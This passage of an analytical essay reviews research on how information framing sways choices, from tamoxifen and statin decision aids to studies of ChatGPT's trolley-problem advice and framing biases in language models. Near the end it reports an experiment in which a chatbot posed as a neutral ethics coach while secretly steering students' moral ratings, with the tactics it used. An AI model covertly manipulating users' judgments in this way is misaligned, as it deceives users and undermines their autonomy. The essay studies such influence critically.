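Later research supports the main result. Benda and colleagues found 17 comparisons of how relative and absolute figures affect what people intend to do. The relative figure had the stronger effect in 14, and the other three showed no significant difference. The pattern held whether the relative figure appeared alone or with other statistics, so adding the absolute numbers may not undo its influence. Most of these studies measured intentions, and there is much less evidence on what patients actually do.

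The international standards for decision aids recommend giving the risk with and without treatment, or the absolute difference, and avoiding relative figures even when the starting risk appears beside them (Trevena, Bonner and colleagues, 2021, *Current Challenges When Using Numbers in Patient Decision Aids*). They also advise against presenting benefits and harms in different formats. A review that Trevena and colleagues cite found that many American guidelines on cancer screening and prevention gave the benefits in relative terms and the harms in absolute terms, which makes the benefits look larger by comparison. In *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025) checked the standards against 1,119 findings. They found strong support for avoiding relative figures and nothing that contradicted any recommendation, although the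 evidence for many of the other recommendations is incomplete.

Researchers agree less about what to use instead. Carling and colleagues lean towards whole numbers, mainly because participants understood and liked them. Benda and colleagues don't call any format better overall, because the best one depends on the communicator's goal. A public health campaign might use the format that persuades the most people, but a decision aid should not.

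Relative figures are also useful. *Relative risk reduction is not enough*, a 2026 paper on heart and kidney trials, recommends that journals print absolute figures as well, but notes that the relative reduction carries over best from one population to another. A doctor can apply it to a patient's own starting risk. A 30% cut lowers risk by 1.8 percentage points for the person in Carling's scenario and by 6 points for someone whose starting risk is 20%. A chatbot that knows the user's age and blood pressure could do this calculation for each user, which a printed leaflet can't. However, Trevena and colleagues found less evidence for personalized estimates than for their other advice.

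A chatbot can also add information that the statin trial left out. Benda and colleagues found moderate to strong evidence that people become more inclined to accept a treatment when they read stories about patients who benefited, or learn what most others chose. Suppose a chatbot tells the woman with the job offer that home care "halves the risk" of a serious fall, and adds that most families in her position manage well. If she then decides to go, she may still care about her father as much as before.

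## Order of information: the tamoxifen trial

People in the statin trial had to imagine that they had high cholesterol, but women at high risk of breast cancer face a similar decision in real life. They can take tamoxifen, which lowers their chance of getting the disease but can cause blood clots, cataracts, hormonal symptoms and, rarely, cancer of the lining of the womb. Ubel, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *Testing whether decision aids introduce cognitive biases*, gave 663 of these women an online decision aid about the drug. All the women got the same basic information, but the researchers varied how they presented it, including whether the risks or the benefits came first.

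*Women's decisions regarding tamoxifen for breast cancer prevention* (2010) describes the same group of women. The researchers wrote to 8,896 patients of two American health care organizations. Only 14% visited the website, and 632 finished the questionnaire that followed the aid. These women were 59 on average, mostly white and well educated, and each had at least a 1.66% chance of developing breast cancer within five years.

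### Five questions in one trial

Each of the five features had two versions. The risks came before or after the benefits. The numbers appeared in tables or in pictographs, which show how many people in a group an outcome would affect. They were given as cases per 100 women or per 1,000, and showed either the total risk or only the change that tamoxifen makes. Only some women also read about competing health risks, such as colon cancer and heart attacks.

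Five features with two versions each make 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A full factorial trial would use all of them, but the researchers chose a fractional factorial design, which uses only some, in this case 16. *Using Fractional Factorial Designs to Untangle the Effects of Patient Decision Aids* (Fagerlin, Nair and colleagues, 2005) sets out the plan. It gives 64 as the size of the full design, which seems to be a slip. The table shows how the 16 versions divide on two of the features, assuming that the 632 women split evenly.

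| | Competing risks included | Not included | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks first | 4 versions, 158 women | 4 versions, 158 women | 8 versions, 316 women |
| Benefits first | 4 versions, 158 women | 4 versions, 158 women | 8 versions, 316 women |
| Total | 8 versions, 316 women | 8 versions, 316 women | 16 versions, 632 women |

Researchers find the effect of order by comparing the women in the first row with those in the second. Half of the women in each row saw pictographs and half saw tables, so the display cannot explain a difference between the rows. They find the effect of the competing risks by comparing the columns. Both comparisons use all 632 women, as do those for the other three features. Five separate trials with the same precision would have needed 3,160 women.

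A smaller trial in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* shows how this works with two features. Each of its 212 participants got a decision analysis, a video and leaflet, both, or neither. The outcome was decisional conflict, a score for how unsure people feel about a decision. The decision analysis lowered it by 9.4 points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 13.0) and the video and leaflet by 4.2 points (0.6 to 7.8). Every participant counted towards both estimates.

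A factorial trial can also reveal interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. To measure the interaction between order and competing risks, researchers calculate the order effect in each column of the table and subtract one from the other. Five features form ten pairs, so there are ten two-way interactions. Together with the five single effects and the overall average, that makes 16 quantities, the most that researchers can estimate from 16 versions.

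The researchers give up separate estimates of the more complicated interactions. One way to choose the versions is to label the two settings of each feature 0 and 1 and keep the combinations whose labels add up to an even number. Every pair of features stays balanced, but each two-way interaction becomes indistinguishable from the three-way interaction of the other three features. If women reacted strangely to one particular mixture of pictographs, numbers per 1,000 and total risks, this would look like an interaction between order and competing risks in the results. Researchers also couldn't tell whether the competing risks cancel the order effect only for women who see pictographs, because that is a three-way interaction too. Fagerlin and colleagues accept this because they expect only a few features and interactions to matter, and they plan further experiments to separate any important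 effects that the first one leaves mixed.

Interactions are also harder to detect than main effects, which matters to anyone who wants to vary several features of a chatbot's replies at once. A trial with 632 women has about an 80% chance of detecting an order effect of *d* = 0.22. It would have the same chance of detecting an interaction if the order effect differed by about 0.45 between the two columns.

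### What the order changed

Ubel and colleagues found that women who learned first about tamoxifen's risks thought more favourably of the drug than women who learned first about its benefits. The information that came last apparently counted for more, which psychologists call a recency effect. Fagerlin, Smith and colleagues (2006) had earlier reported on 623 of the women in *Decision Aid Design Decisions Had Significant Impact on Patients' Knowledge, Risk Perceptions*. Those who read the risks last worried more about side effects and thought they were more common. If order had no effect, differences this large would arise less than 2% of the time.

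In a trial of this size, a result that clear implies a difference of at least about 0.19 standard deviations, or nearly 0.2 points on the five-point worry scale. That is a small effect, but it is an average over all the women, and Ubel and colleagues found no order effect among the half who also read about competing health risks. If the effect was really absent in that half, it must have been about twice the average in the other half.

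"Absent" may be too strong, though. An estimate from 316 women has a margin of error of about 0.22 standard deviations, so a small order effect could have remained. The 2006 report says only that the competing risks decreased the order effects on a number of measures.

Women who read the added figures were less interested in finding out more about tamoxifen. This could be sensible, since a woman may find breast cancer less pressing after comparing her chance of it with her chance of a heart attack. But the aid's developers removed one influence by adding another, and they have to decide whether the second is acceptable.

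The order of information changed women's opinions of tamoxifen more clearly than their plans to take it. In the 2006 report, the display format was the feature linked to those plans, and women who saw pictographs were less likely to say they would take the drug in the next year. Only about 6% of all the women thought they were likely to take it, so no feature could have lowered that number much.

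The extra worry about side effects may not be a value shift, because the same women also thought side effects were more common. A woman can worry more about a blood clot because she thinks it is more likely, without minding blood clots any more than before. As in the statin trial, further questions would have been needed to distinguish a change in values from a change in perceived risk.

### Why the last item might weigh most

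Heard, Rakow and Foulsham (2018), in *Understanding the effect of information presentation order and orientation on information search*, suggest that people recall most easily what they read last, so it has more influence on the opinion they give. The tamoxifen trial offers some support for this. According to Stalmeier and colleagues, women who read the risks last scored higher on a knowledge test, again only if they had not read about competing risks. Four of the six questions on the test were about side effects, which these women had just read about.

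Another explanation is that people revise their opinion as they read, which gives later facts more weight. Suppose a woman starts at 50 on a 100-point scale of how much she likes the drug. The benefits alone would justify a rating of 80 and the risks alone a rating of 20, and each set of facts moves her rating halfway toward the one it justifies. If she reads the benefits first, her rating rises to 65 and then falls to 42.5. If she reads the risks first, it falls to 35 and then rises to 57.5. The order changes her final rating by 15 points because the second revision halves the influence of the first.

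Heard and colleagues cite the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn, who found that recency is more common when people respond after each piece of information. When people respond only at the end, the first item more often has the most influence, because it is their starting point for judging the rest. The first item also more often has the most influence in long lists, whichever way people respond.

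Heard and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on aspirin that fits this account. Patients in a doctor's waiting room rated aspirin treatment before and after reading about it. Ratings fell by 10.9 points out of 100 when the risks came last and by 5.2 when the benefits came last, and patients who read the benefits last were more than twice as likely to consent. Rating the treatment before reading about it may have encouraged patients to revise their opinion step by step. The list of risks was also longer than the list of benefits.

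Heard and colleagues removed both features in two studies with 108 and 44 students. They put three risks and three benefits of equal length in one table and asked for opinions only afterwards. Order had no consistent effect on how the students rated four common treatments. However, eye tracking in the second study showed that students spent about half of their reading time on the benefits when these came first, but only about 40% when the risks came first.

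The tamoxifen result doesn't fit well with Hogarth and Einhorn's findings. The aid and its questions took 49 minutes on average, and the women gave their opinions after reading everything, so any order effect should have favored the first item. Perhaps they formed opinions as they read, without being asked, or perhaps after so much reading they remembered the end best. If memory is the explanation, the effect should fade within days, and asking the women for the same ratings a week later would have tested this.

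The competing risks could have cancelled the effect by giving women a standard for judging each number as it appeared, so that its position mattered less. If the competing risks came after everything else, they may also have cancelled the effect because neither the risks nor the benefits came last.

People in a conversation usually react to one reply before they read the next, as in the step-by-step procedure. If the woman with the job offer asks first about her career and then about her father, the discussion of her father may weigh more heavily because it came second. A table she can look over in her own time would probably have less of this effect.

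### Three months later

In *What I Said Isn't What I Did*, Fagerlin, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2007) emailed the women three months after they used the aid. Of the 630 women, 335 (53%) replied. The table compares what all the women expected to do with what those who replied had done.

| | Thought it likely | Had done it |
|---|---|---|
| Look for more information about tamoxifen | 29% | 5% |
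| Talk to a doctor about it | 30% | 6% |
| Take it | 6% | 1% (3 women) |

The comparison for taking the drug is slightly unfair, because the question asked about the next year and some women may have started later. Still, tamoxifen requires a prescription, and only about 20 of the women who replied had talked to a doctor about it. The women who didn't reply are unlikely to have done more, since women interested in the drug had more reason to answer an email about it.

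The trial shows that order changed what women thought of tamoxifen, but three users are too few to tell whether it also changed who took the drug. Even if all three had read the risks first, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided a quarter of the time.

Most of the women probably meant what they said, but ticking "likely" on a website is easier than making an appointment to see a doctor. Poor recall may also have contributed. Only 40% could recall their five-year risk of breast cancer to within 5 percentage points. That margin was generous, because a woman at the average risk of about 2.6% could have given any answer up to about 7% and been counted as correct. Only 16% had gone back to the aid to check.

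Attitudes are still worth measuring, because they can reveal a bias in the information when the actual behaviour is too rare to show it. But a favourable attitude doesn't indicate a good decision. In the questionnaire that followed the aid, 13% of the women got all four questions about side effects wrong, yet they made up 31% of those who thought they would take tamoxifen. An aid that raised interest in the drug might have done so by leaving more women unaware of its side effects.

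### The names and order of options

The tamoxifen trial varied the order of facts about one option. An advisor who compares several options must also decide which to describe first. For example, a chatbot could discuss moving before staying and, for each, give the advantages before the drawbacks. An experimenter who reversed the whole reply would change both orders at once and could not tell which one mattered.

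Heard and colleagues expect a table's layout to affect how people compare options. When two options stand side by side, readers look across the rows, so they will probably compare the options one point at a time. When one option stands above the other, readers will more likely form an overall opinion of each. The researchers based this prediction on how students read the risks and benefits of a single treatment, and did not test it with two treatments.

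Names can also matter, as they did in the lung cancer experiment. Cherkasky, Veazie and colleagues (2014), in *Decision Aids*, gave 523 people an aid about preventing heart disease and strokes. One group chose between aspirin and statins, while the other saw the same facts about "Medication A" and "Medication B". Seeing the names multiplied the odds of choosing aspirin by 3.8, enough to raise its share from, for example, 44% to 75%.

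The names may have added relevant information, because people who have taken aspirin for years know how well they tolerate it. To check this, the researchers also asked participants to rate the two drugs' risks and benefits. Those who saw the names rated statins less favourably on both, especially on risks, although they had read the same information. Cherkasky and colleagues conclude that the names changed how people interpreted the facts, and suggest that decision aids may need to hide the names until people have made a first comparison.

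This works for pills but not for most moral questions. The woman with the job offer will know whether "option A" or "option B" means leaving her father. The advisor can only choose how to describe that option, and calling it "leaving him" may lead her to a different answer than calling it "moving for work".

### Ordering by what the user values

An aid has to present something first, and it could start with whatever matters most to the person using it. *Development and preliminary user testing of the DCIDA* (Bansback, Li and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that does this by ordering the consequences of the options rather than the options themselves. The user first divides 100 points among the consequences according to how much each matters to her. The program then explains them in that order, and she rates how well each option does on each one. A summary table then lists the consequences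 she cares about most first, in the tallest rows, with paler shading for the option that does better on each.

The program also selects an option for her, which she can change. It multiplies each weight by the option's score on that consequence, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total:

total = sum of (weight × score)

Suppose a patient with sleep apnoea, which interrupts breathing at night, can use either an effective but inconvenient breathing machine or a mouthpiece. She weights effectiveness at 60% and convenience at 40%, and scores the machine 90 and 30 on these and the mouthpiece 60 and 70 (the numbers are made up). The machine gets 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66 and the mouthpiece gets 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 70 = 64, so the program selects the machine. With weights of 55% and 45%, the totals would be 63 and 64.5, and the program would select the mouthpiece.

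Few people know their own priorities to within five points. Bansback and colleagues list unstable values among the problems they want to solve, and they hope an opening exercise will help people settle them. If it doesn't, the program may take a person's rough guess and reinforce it with the order of information, the row sizes and a default.

The only test Bansback and colleagues report involved 20 healthy volunteers, who used an ordinary decision aid for an imagined illness and then the new program. With the new program, they spent 21% more time looking at the feature that mattered most to them, and seven changed their preferred option. But everyone used the ordinary aid first, so some may have changed their minds only because they had a second chance to think. The test also cannot separate the effect of the ordering from that of the default. A factorial trial could, and the researchers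 plan to test the components individually.

Such a trial would need a carefully chosen outcome measure. The program selects the option that best fits the weights a person has just entered, so anyone who accepts that option without reading anything will score perfectly on value-choice concordance, the obvious measure for a program meant to help people choose in line with their values.

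## One-sided chatbot advice on the trolley problem

Unlike the program Bansback and colleagues built, ChatGPT gave moral advice without first asking users what mattered to them, at least in December 2022, two weeks after its release. *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an early experiment on whether such advice changes people's moral judgments.

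The researchers first asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, changing the wording and starting a new conversation each time. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and some against it. The researchers kept three of each, so they had a directive advisor (one that argues for a particular answer) for each side.

A week later they recruited 1,851 US residents for a five-minute online study that paid $1.25. Each participant read one version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can hit a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger onto the track. Most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

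Participants then read one of the six answers, attributed to either ChatGPT or "a moral advisor", and judged whether the sacrifice was right. There were 24 groups, one for each combination of two dilemmas, two sources and six answers (three for each direction of advice).

In the bridge version, 63% of those who read ChatGPT's advice to push the stranger thought pushing was right, compared with 25% of those who read its advice not to. When the same texts were attributed to a moral advisor, the shares were 72% and 17%. So the advice reversed the majority verdict, whichever source people saw. It also changed verdicts in the switch version. The difference there was nearly four times its standard error for both sources, far more than chance would normally produce.

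### The participants who were left out

These results cover only 767 of the 1,851 participants. After the verdict, everyone had to identify who had advised them and which side the advice supported, and the researchers excluded the 59% who got either question wrong. They had registered this rule in advance, so they didn't pick it to suit the results, but it can still exaggerate the effect. People who disagreed with the advice may have been more likely to fail the check, because they skimmed the advice or later remembered it as supporting their own view.

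Suppose the advice had no effect and half of each group approved of pushing. If 60% of the people who agreed with the advice passed the check but only 30% of those who disagreed did, two thirds of the remaining participants would approve in the group advised to push, compared with one third in the group advised not to. The exclusions alone would create a gap of 33 percentage points.

The whole 38-point gap for ChatGPT could arise in this way only if people who agreed with the advice passed about 2.3 times as often as people who disagreed. That is a big difference, so at least some of the effect is probably real, but nobody can tell how much from the 767 alone. Halpern and colleagues handled a similar problem by also reporting results for all their patients.

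### What people think they would have judged

Krügel and colleagues also asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said they would. Since there were only two possible verdicts, the other 20% were in effect saying they would have given the opposite one. The answers therefore show which verdict each participant thought they would have given without the advice.

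Perfectly accurate participants might have given a figure close to 80%, so it isn't good evidence that people underestimate how easily they are swayed. In the bridge version, 63% approved of pushing after ChatGPT argued for it, and 25% after it argued against it. If 40% would have approved with no advice, the advice changed the verdicts of 23% of one group and 15% of the other, or 19% on average. The other 81% could truthfully have said that it made no difference. The average is the same for any starting share between 25% and 63%, provided that the advice didn't push anyone the opposite way.

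The imagined verdicts are better evidence. If participants knew whether the advice had swayed them, the randomly assigned groups should have imagined about the same verdicts. Instead, each group's imagined verdicts leaned toward the advice it had received, in both dilemmas and for both sources. The lean was detectably smaller than in the actual verdicts only for the moral advisor in the bridge version. Some of the 20% had apparently judged against the advice and then imagined that, without it, they would have given the verdict it recommended, which suggests that they were guessing or had misread the question.

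So the participants, as a group, did not correct for the advice. That doesn't prove they were unaware of its influence. Some may have noticed it and not wanted to admit it, and others may have found the argument convincing and assumed they would have thought of it themselves. The exclusions could also have affected the result. If people who already agreed with the advice passed the check more often, many of them were right to say they would have judged the same without it, and their answers would make the imagined verdicts lean toward the advice.

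Participants thought others were easier to sway. Only 67% expected other participants to have made the same judgment without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others. These self-reports may reflect people's self-image more than the effect of the advice.

### A comparison with no advice

Every participant in the 2023 experiment read advice, so the experiment can't show whether the advice to push, the advice not to push, or both changed their verdicts. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) added a group in Japan that read no advice. Of these 111 people, 50.5% approved of hitting the switch and 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger. Another 1,814 people read advice written by GPT-4 and attributed to either ChatGPT or an expert. The advice was about one of the two trolley dilemmas or a choice about money or surgeons.

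Advice in either direction shifted verdicts in the switch version. In the bridge version it had no detectable effect, although with more than 100 people per group the study would easily have detected an effect close to 38 points. The people without advice had answered an earlier survey, so the comparison between them and the people who received advice is not properly randomized. But Ikeda did randomize the direction of the advice, and the bridge result plainly conflicts with the American one.

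Ikeda suggests that Japanese participants may be especially hard to persuade about an act that feels so repugnant. The results may also differ because the studies used different advice texts, or because Ikeda analysed everyone who answered, whereas Krügel and colleagues analysed only people who remembered the advice correctly.

Ikeda also asked participants what verdict they thought they would have given without the advice, and counted them as influenced if this differed from their actual verdict. By this measure, people who tend to doubt their own decisions were more easily influenced, and trust in AI made no difference. However, if people can't tell when advice has swayed them, the analysis identifies those who think they were influenced, who may not be the people who actually were.

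### Advice without reasons

A chatbot's influence might come from the arguments it gives for its recommendation. In May 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested this for *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025). They took one of the earlier answers for the sacrifice and one against, and made a second version of each by deleting the argument and keeping the recommendation. They used only the bridge version of the dilemma and again named either ChatGPT or a moral advisor as the source, which made eight groups. The analysis covers the 1,269 people who passed the same kind of check as before. The table gives the share in each experiment who thought pushing the stranger was right.

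| | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 data, ChatGPT, with reasons | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| 2022 data, moral advisor, with reasons | 72% | 17% | 55 points |
| 2023 data, ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| 2023 data, ChatGPT, no reasons | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| 2023 data, moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| 2023 data, moral advisor, no reasons | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

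If anything, the advice worked slightly better without reasons. Averaged over the two sources, the gap was about 6 points smaller when the advice included reasons. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 16 points smaller to 3 points larger, so these particular arguments can have added very little.

Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot probably weakened its effect slightly, although Krügel and colleagues conclude that the source makes almost no difference. In the table, the gap is smaller for ChatGPT in every comparison. The difference between the sources narrowly missed statistical significance in the first experiment (p = 0.054). In the second, it averaged about 10 points, with a confidence interval from roughly 0 to 19.

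Neither the reasons nor the source matters much to whether people follow the advice. Krügel and colleagues argue that people find moral dilemmas unpleasant to decide, so they welcome any recommendation that spares them the effort and justify it to themselves afterwards. They support this with ratings that participants gave after their verdicts. People who had followed ChatGPT's advice rated it as more plausible than people who had followed the same text from a moral advisor (4.31 against 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6, when it included reasons), although they thought ChatGPT had less moral authority. The researchers think these people made up for the weak authority by persuading themselves that the argument was strong.

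The advice may have relieved people of a hard decision, but the experiment didn't measure how hard they found it or whether they felt relieved. They may just as well have taken the recommendation as a hint about the expected answer. Or the reasons may have added nothing, because almost anyone reading the bridge dilemma would notice that five lives are more than one. The relief explanation also seems an odd fit for the bridge dilemma, since most people reject pushing without much hesitation. It fits Ikeda's study better, where advice affected the evenly split switch dilemma but not the bridge dilemma. *Justification optional*, the published version of the follow-up, is more cautious and proposes only that advice "might" offer an easy way out.

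Researchers could test whether people follow advice for relief by asking how torn they feel before they see any. If so, those who feel most torn should follow unreasoned advice most often. Researchers could also use dilemmas where the best argument is not obvious, so that an advisor's reasons could affect the choice. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) considered this distinction between deferring to advice and being convinced by it when they studied everyday moral dilemmas in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. In their first study, AI persuaded participants as much as human advisors did, even though participants rated the humans as more trustworthy.

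### One message about an unfamiliar case

In both of Krügel's experiments, each participant gave one verdict after one message. Participants hadn't asked the question and couldn't reply to the answer, and their decisions had no consequences. Hardly anyone has faced a choice like the one on the bridge, so people may have less firm views about it than about looking after a parent.

Participants gave no verdict before reading the advice. Random assignment still allows the average effect to be estimated, but it can't show which people changed their minds or how sure they had been. In one of four studies in a University of Regensburg dissertation, Wolff had people decide, read advice from an AI or a human, and decide again. People were much less likely to stick to their first decision when the advice opposed it, and AI and human advice had similar effects.

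Krügel and colleagues also didn't contact participants again, so their results are evidence of a choice shift only in the minutes after the advice. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), by contrast, reports on a longer exchange and a two-week follow-up. A value shift would mean that people who had read the advice to push also gave more weight to the number of lives in other cases. Krügel and colleagues couldn't test for this because each of their participants judged only one case.

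### How wording changes a model's answer

By the time of the follow-up, ChatGPT recognized the trolley problem and no longer took sides. Krügel and colleagues had called its earlier advice random, but a chatbot can contradict itself either because its answers to the same question vary or because they depend on how the user words the question. Random advice would push users in both directions, so its effects would partly cancel out. If the advice depended on wording, the direction of the push would depend on how each user asked.

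Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared people with four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. They also tended to answer "no", so reversing the question could reverse the advice. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model may answer "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on it. In dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, reversing the question shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points and the models' by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

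The biases seem to come from the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Cheung and colleagues found them in the chat version of Llama 3.1 but not in the version without that training.

Newer models still have such biases. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 20 dilemmas to ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, reversing the question, the printed order of the answers and their labels. At least one of these changes affected each model's answers. With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse a course of action when endorsing it meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". This estimate is based on fewer usable answers than planned. Turning reasoning on narrowed the gap by about 70 points. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost consistent on the same test, but when Huang replaced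 "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, whether approving of the act or opposing it.

The models were steadier when they could answer in their own words. Their free-text decisions agreed closely with their ratings on numerical scales, which is reassuring because people who consult a chatbot rarely ask for a one-word answer. But Huang varied only the question, not the story.

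A chatbot's answer to the trolley problem can depend on whether the user asks for advice. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked GPT-4o, "Should I pull the lever?", and got a "yes" 14% of the time. Most of the other replies were refusals or evasions. When the question was whether pulling the lever is morally permissible, GPT-4o said "yes" 99% of the time. Two reasoning models approved of pulling the lever at least 86% of the time in every wording. But one of them, o3-mini, endorsed pushing the stranger in 2% of replies when the prompt only named the dilemma and in 71% when the prompt described it. Answers to the same question also changed over time. The same version of GPT-4o had said "yes" to "Should I pull the lever?" 30% of the time nine days before the test that produced the 14% figure.

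A model's advice can also be inconsistent because it depends on what will happen if the user does nothing. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a friend who could put a badly injured deer out of its misery. In one version he waits for your instruction, and in the other he will go ahead unless you stop him. A model that advises against stepping in both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second. Across 218 such pairs, eight mostly small or older models advised inaction in both versions between 6% and 55% of the time. The researchers chose contested cases, so the rates would be lower for ordinary questions.

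### How a user's framing returns as advice

People who consult a chatbot about their own lives also choose how to tell the story. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tests the effect of this choice with 2,939 real disputes from the same Reddit forum. Small edits to the text changed 7.5% of the models' verdicts, no more than usually change when a model is asked the same thing twice. Telling the same conflict from a different point of view changed 24.3%. Most of the changes were in morally ambiguous cases, where people are also most likely to want advice.

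Suppose the woman with the job offer asks, "Should I take the job?" A model that tends to answer "no" advises her to stay with her father and gives sensible reasons. If she had asked, "Should I turn the job down?", the same model might have advised her to go. Her wording determined the advice, but she takes it for an outside opinion and may give it as much weight as a friend's.

As a crude estimate, if the way people tell a story changes a quarter of a chatbot's answers, and opposite answers lead 38% of people to opposite verdicts, then about 9% of people would reach a different verdict because of how they told the story. The true figure could easily be much lower, since the 38% comes from an artificial dilemma and a heavily filtered sample. In *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), Maier said it is still an open question how far the models' biases sway people's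 judgments.

This effect would be hard to measure. If the woman already leans toward staying and words her question accordingly, the advice may only make her more certain, and comparing her verdicts before and after would show no change. Krügel and colleagues wrote the questions themselves, so their participants could not influence the advice. To detect the effect, researchers would have to let participants describe the problem in their own words, then randomly give each of them an answer to either that description or a neutral rewrite of it.

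## A chatbot told to change moral ratings, with a two-week follow-up

Participants in Krügel and colleagues' study read one message and gave one verdict. In April 2026, Yue Teng, Benjamin Becker and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong reported an experiment in which people discussed moral cases with a chatbot, rated each case before and after, and rated it again two weeks later. They titled their paper *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, and Becker said in Ming Pao's *AI Era* that five minutes with AI can alter a person's moral standards. The ratings did change, but it is less clear how much of the change the chatbot caused and whether anyone's values changed too.

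Each of the 53 students went through eight rounds. Each round began with a one-sentence description of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting his relative despite her poor performance, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. The student rated how immoral this was from 1 to 9 and how much punishment it deserved, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and then gave both ratings again. The chatbot discussed the case in four of the rounds, while in the four control rounds it kept to harmless topics such as whether cats or dogs are better. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of the students rated all eight cases again.

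The instructions for the chatbot that discussed the cases described it as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" but told it to secretly raise any student's rating below 5 and lower any rating above 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. To make a student stricter, it could ask about foreseeable harm or the duties of the person's role in the case. To make a student more lenient, it could ask what pressure that person was under or whether the damage could be undone.

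All 47 students who returned had rated at least one discussed case above 5, but only 26 had also rated one below 5. The table shows the average ratings given by those 26.

| | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed toward strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed toward leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Control rounds | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

In both directions, ratings right after the conversation and two weeks later differed significantly from the initial ratings. Among all 47 students, the push toward leniency had a somewhat larger effect, lowering ratings by 0.50 points immediately and 0.67 points after two weeks. Teng and colleagues write that the effects grew stronger over time, but the changes between the second and third ratings could easily be due to chance.

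Punishment ratings moved less, rising from 3.23 to 3.94 when the chatbot pushed for strictness and falling from 6.52 to 6.35 when it pushed for leniency. Neither change was significant, although the rise was significant by the follow-up. The researchers conclude that the chatbot specifically influenced judgments of immorality, which its instructions targeted. With so few students, the chatbot may equally have had a weaker effect of the same kind on punishment ratings.

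### Regression to the mean

The chatbot always pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, but low ratings tend to rise and high ones tend to fall anyway when people rate the same thing twice. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A rating reflects a person's settled view plus whatever affected her at that moment, such as a hasty reading or a forgiving mood. Ratings below 5 include many that a passing influence pushed down. The next time people rate, such influences are as likely to push up as down, so the average of those ratings rises even if nobody has changed her mind. *Regression to the mean* (2005), an article in an epidemiology journal, warns that the problem is more noticeable when researchers follow up a subgroup selected by its first measurement, as Teng and colleagues did.

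A simple formula gives the size of the effect:

expected second rating = mean + reliability × (first rating − mean)

Reliability here is the correlation between first and second ratings when nothing happens in between. It is 1 if people repeat themselves exactly and 0 if their first answer says nothing about their second. The 47 students who returned had an average first rating of 6.06. Assume a reliability of 0.8:

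- Low ratings: 6.06 + 0.8 × (3.19 − 6.06) = 3.76, a rise of 0.57
- High ratings: 6.06 + 0.8 × (7.49 − 6.06) = 7.20, a fall of 0.29

The observed changes right after the conversation were a rise of 1.25 and a fall of 0.39. On these assumptions, regression would account for nearly half of the rise and about three quarters of the fall.

This calculation is an illustration, because both inputs are uncertain. The control cases averaged lower, at 5.40, and with that mean the expected fall would be 0.42, slightly more than the observed fall. But most students probably remembered a rating they had given five minutes earlier, so the reliability may have been well above 0.8 and the regression smaller. After two weeks they would remember less. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had 288 people judge six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, and then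 judge them again about a week later. The average correlation between the two judgments was 0.66. The next table applies that figure to the two-week ratings.

| | Toward strictness | Toward leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Observed right after | +1.25 | −0.39 |
| Regression alone, reliability 0.8 | +0.57 | −0.29 |
| Observed two weeks later | +1.48 | −0.53 |
| Regression alone, reliability 0.66 | +0.98 | −0.49 |

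About a third of the two-week change toward strictness remains unexplained, but hardly any of the change toward leniency. (For all 47 students, regression would explain 0.48 of the 0.67-point fall.)

Regression to the mean can look like influence even when no influence is possible. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean*, asked 13 students to rate the attractiveness of 280 faces. For each rating, a computer generated a nearby "group rating", usually higher or lower, but never showed it to the student. When the students rated the faces again half an hour later, their ratings had moved toward the hidden group ratings. The effect disappeared when Yu and Chen compared faces with similar first ratings.

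Such findings can still reflect some real influence. Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015), in *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, ran a similar experiment with 54 women, but showed half of them the group ratings. Ratings moved toward the group in both halves, but they moved more among the women who had seen the group ratings. Regression and real influence both contributed to the shift, and the same is probably true of the chatbot experiment.

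### Why the control ratings need splitting

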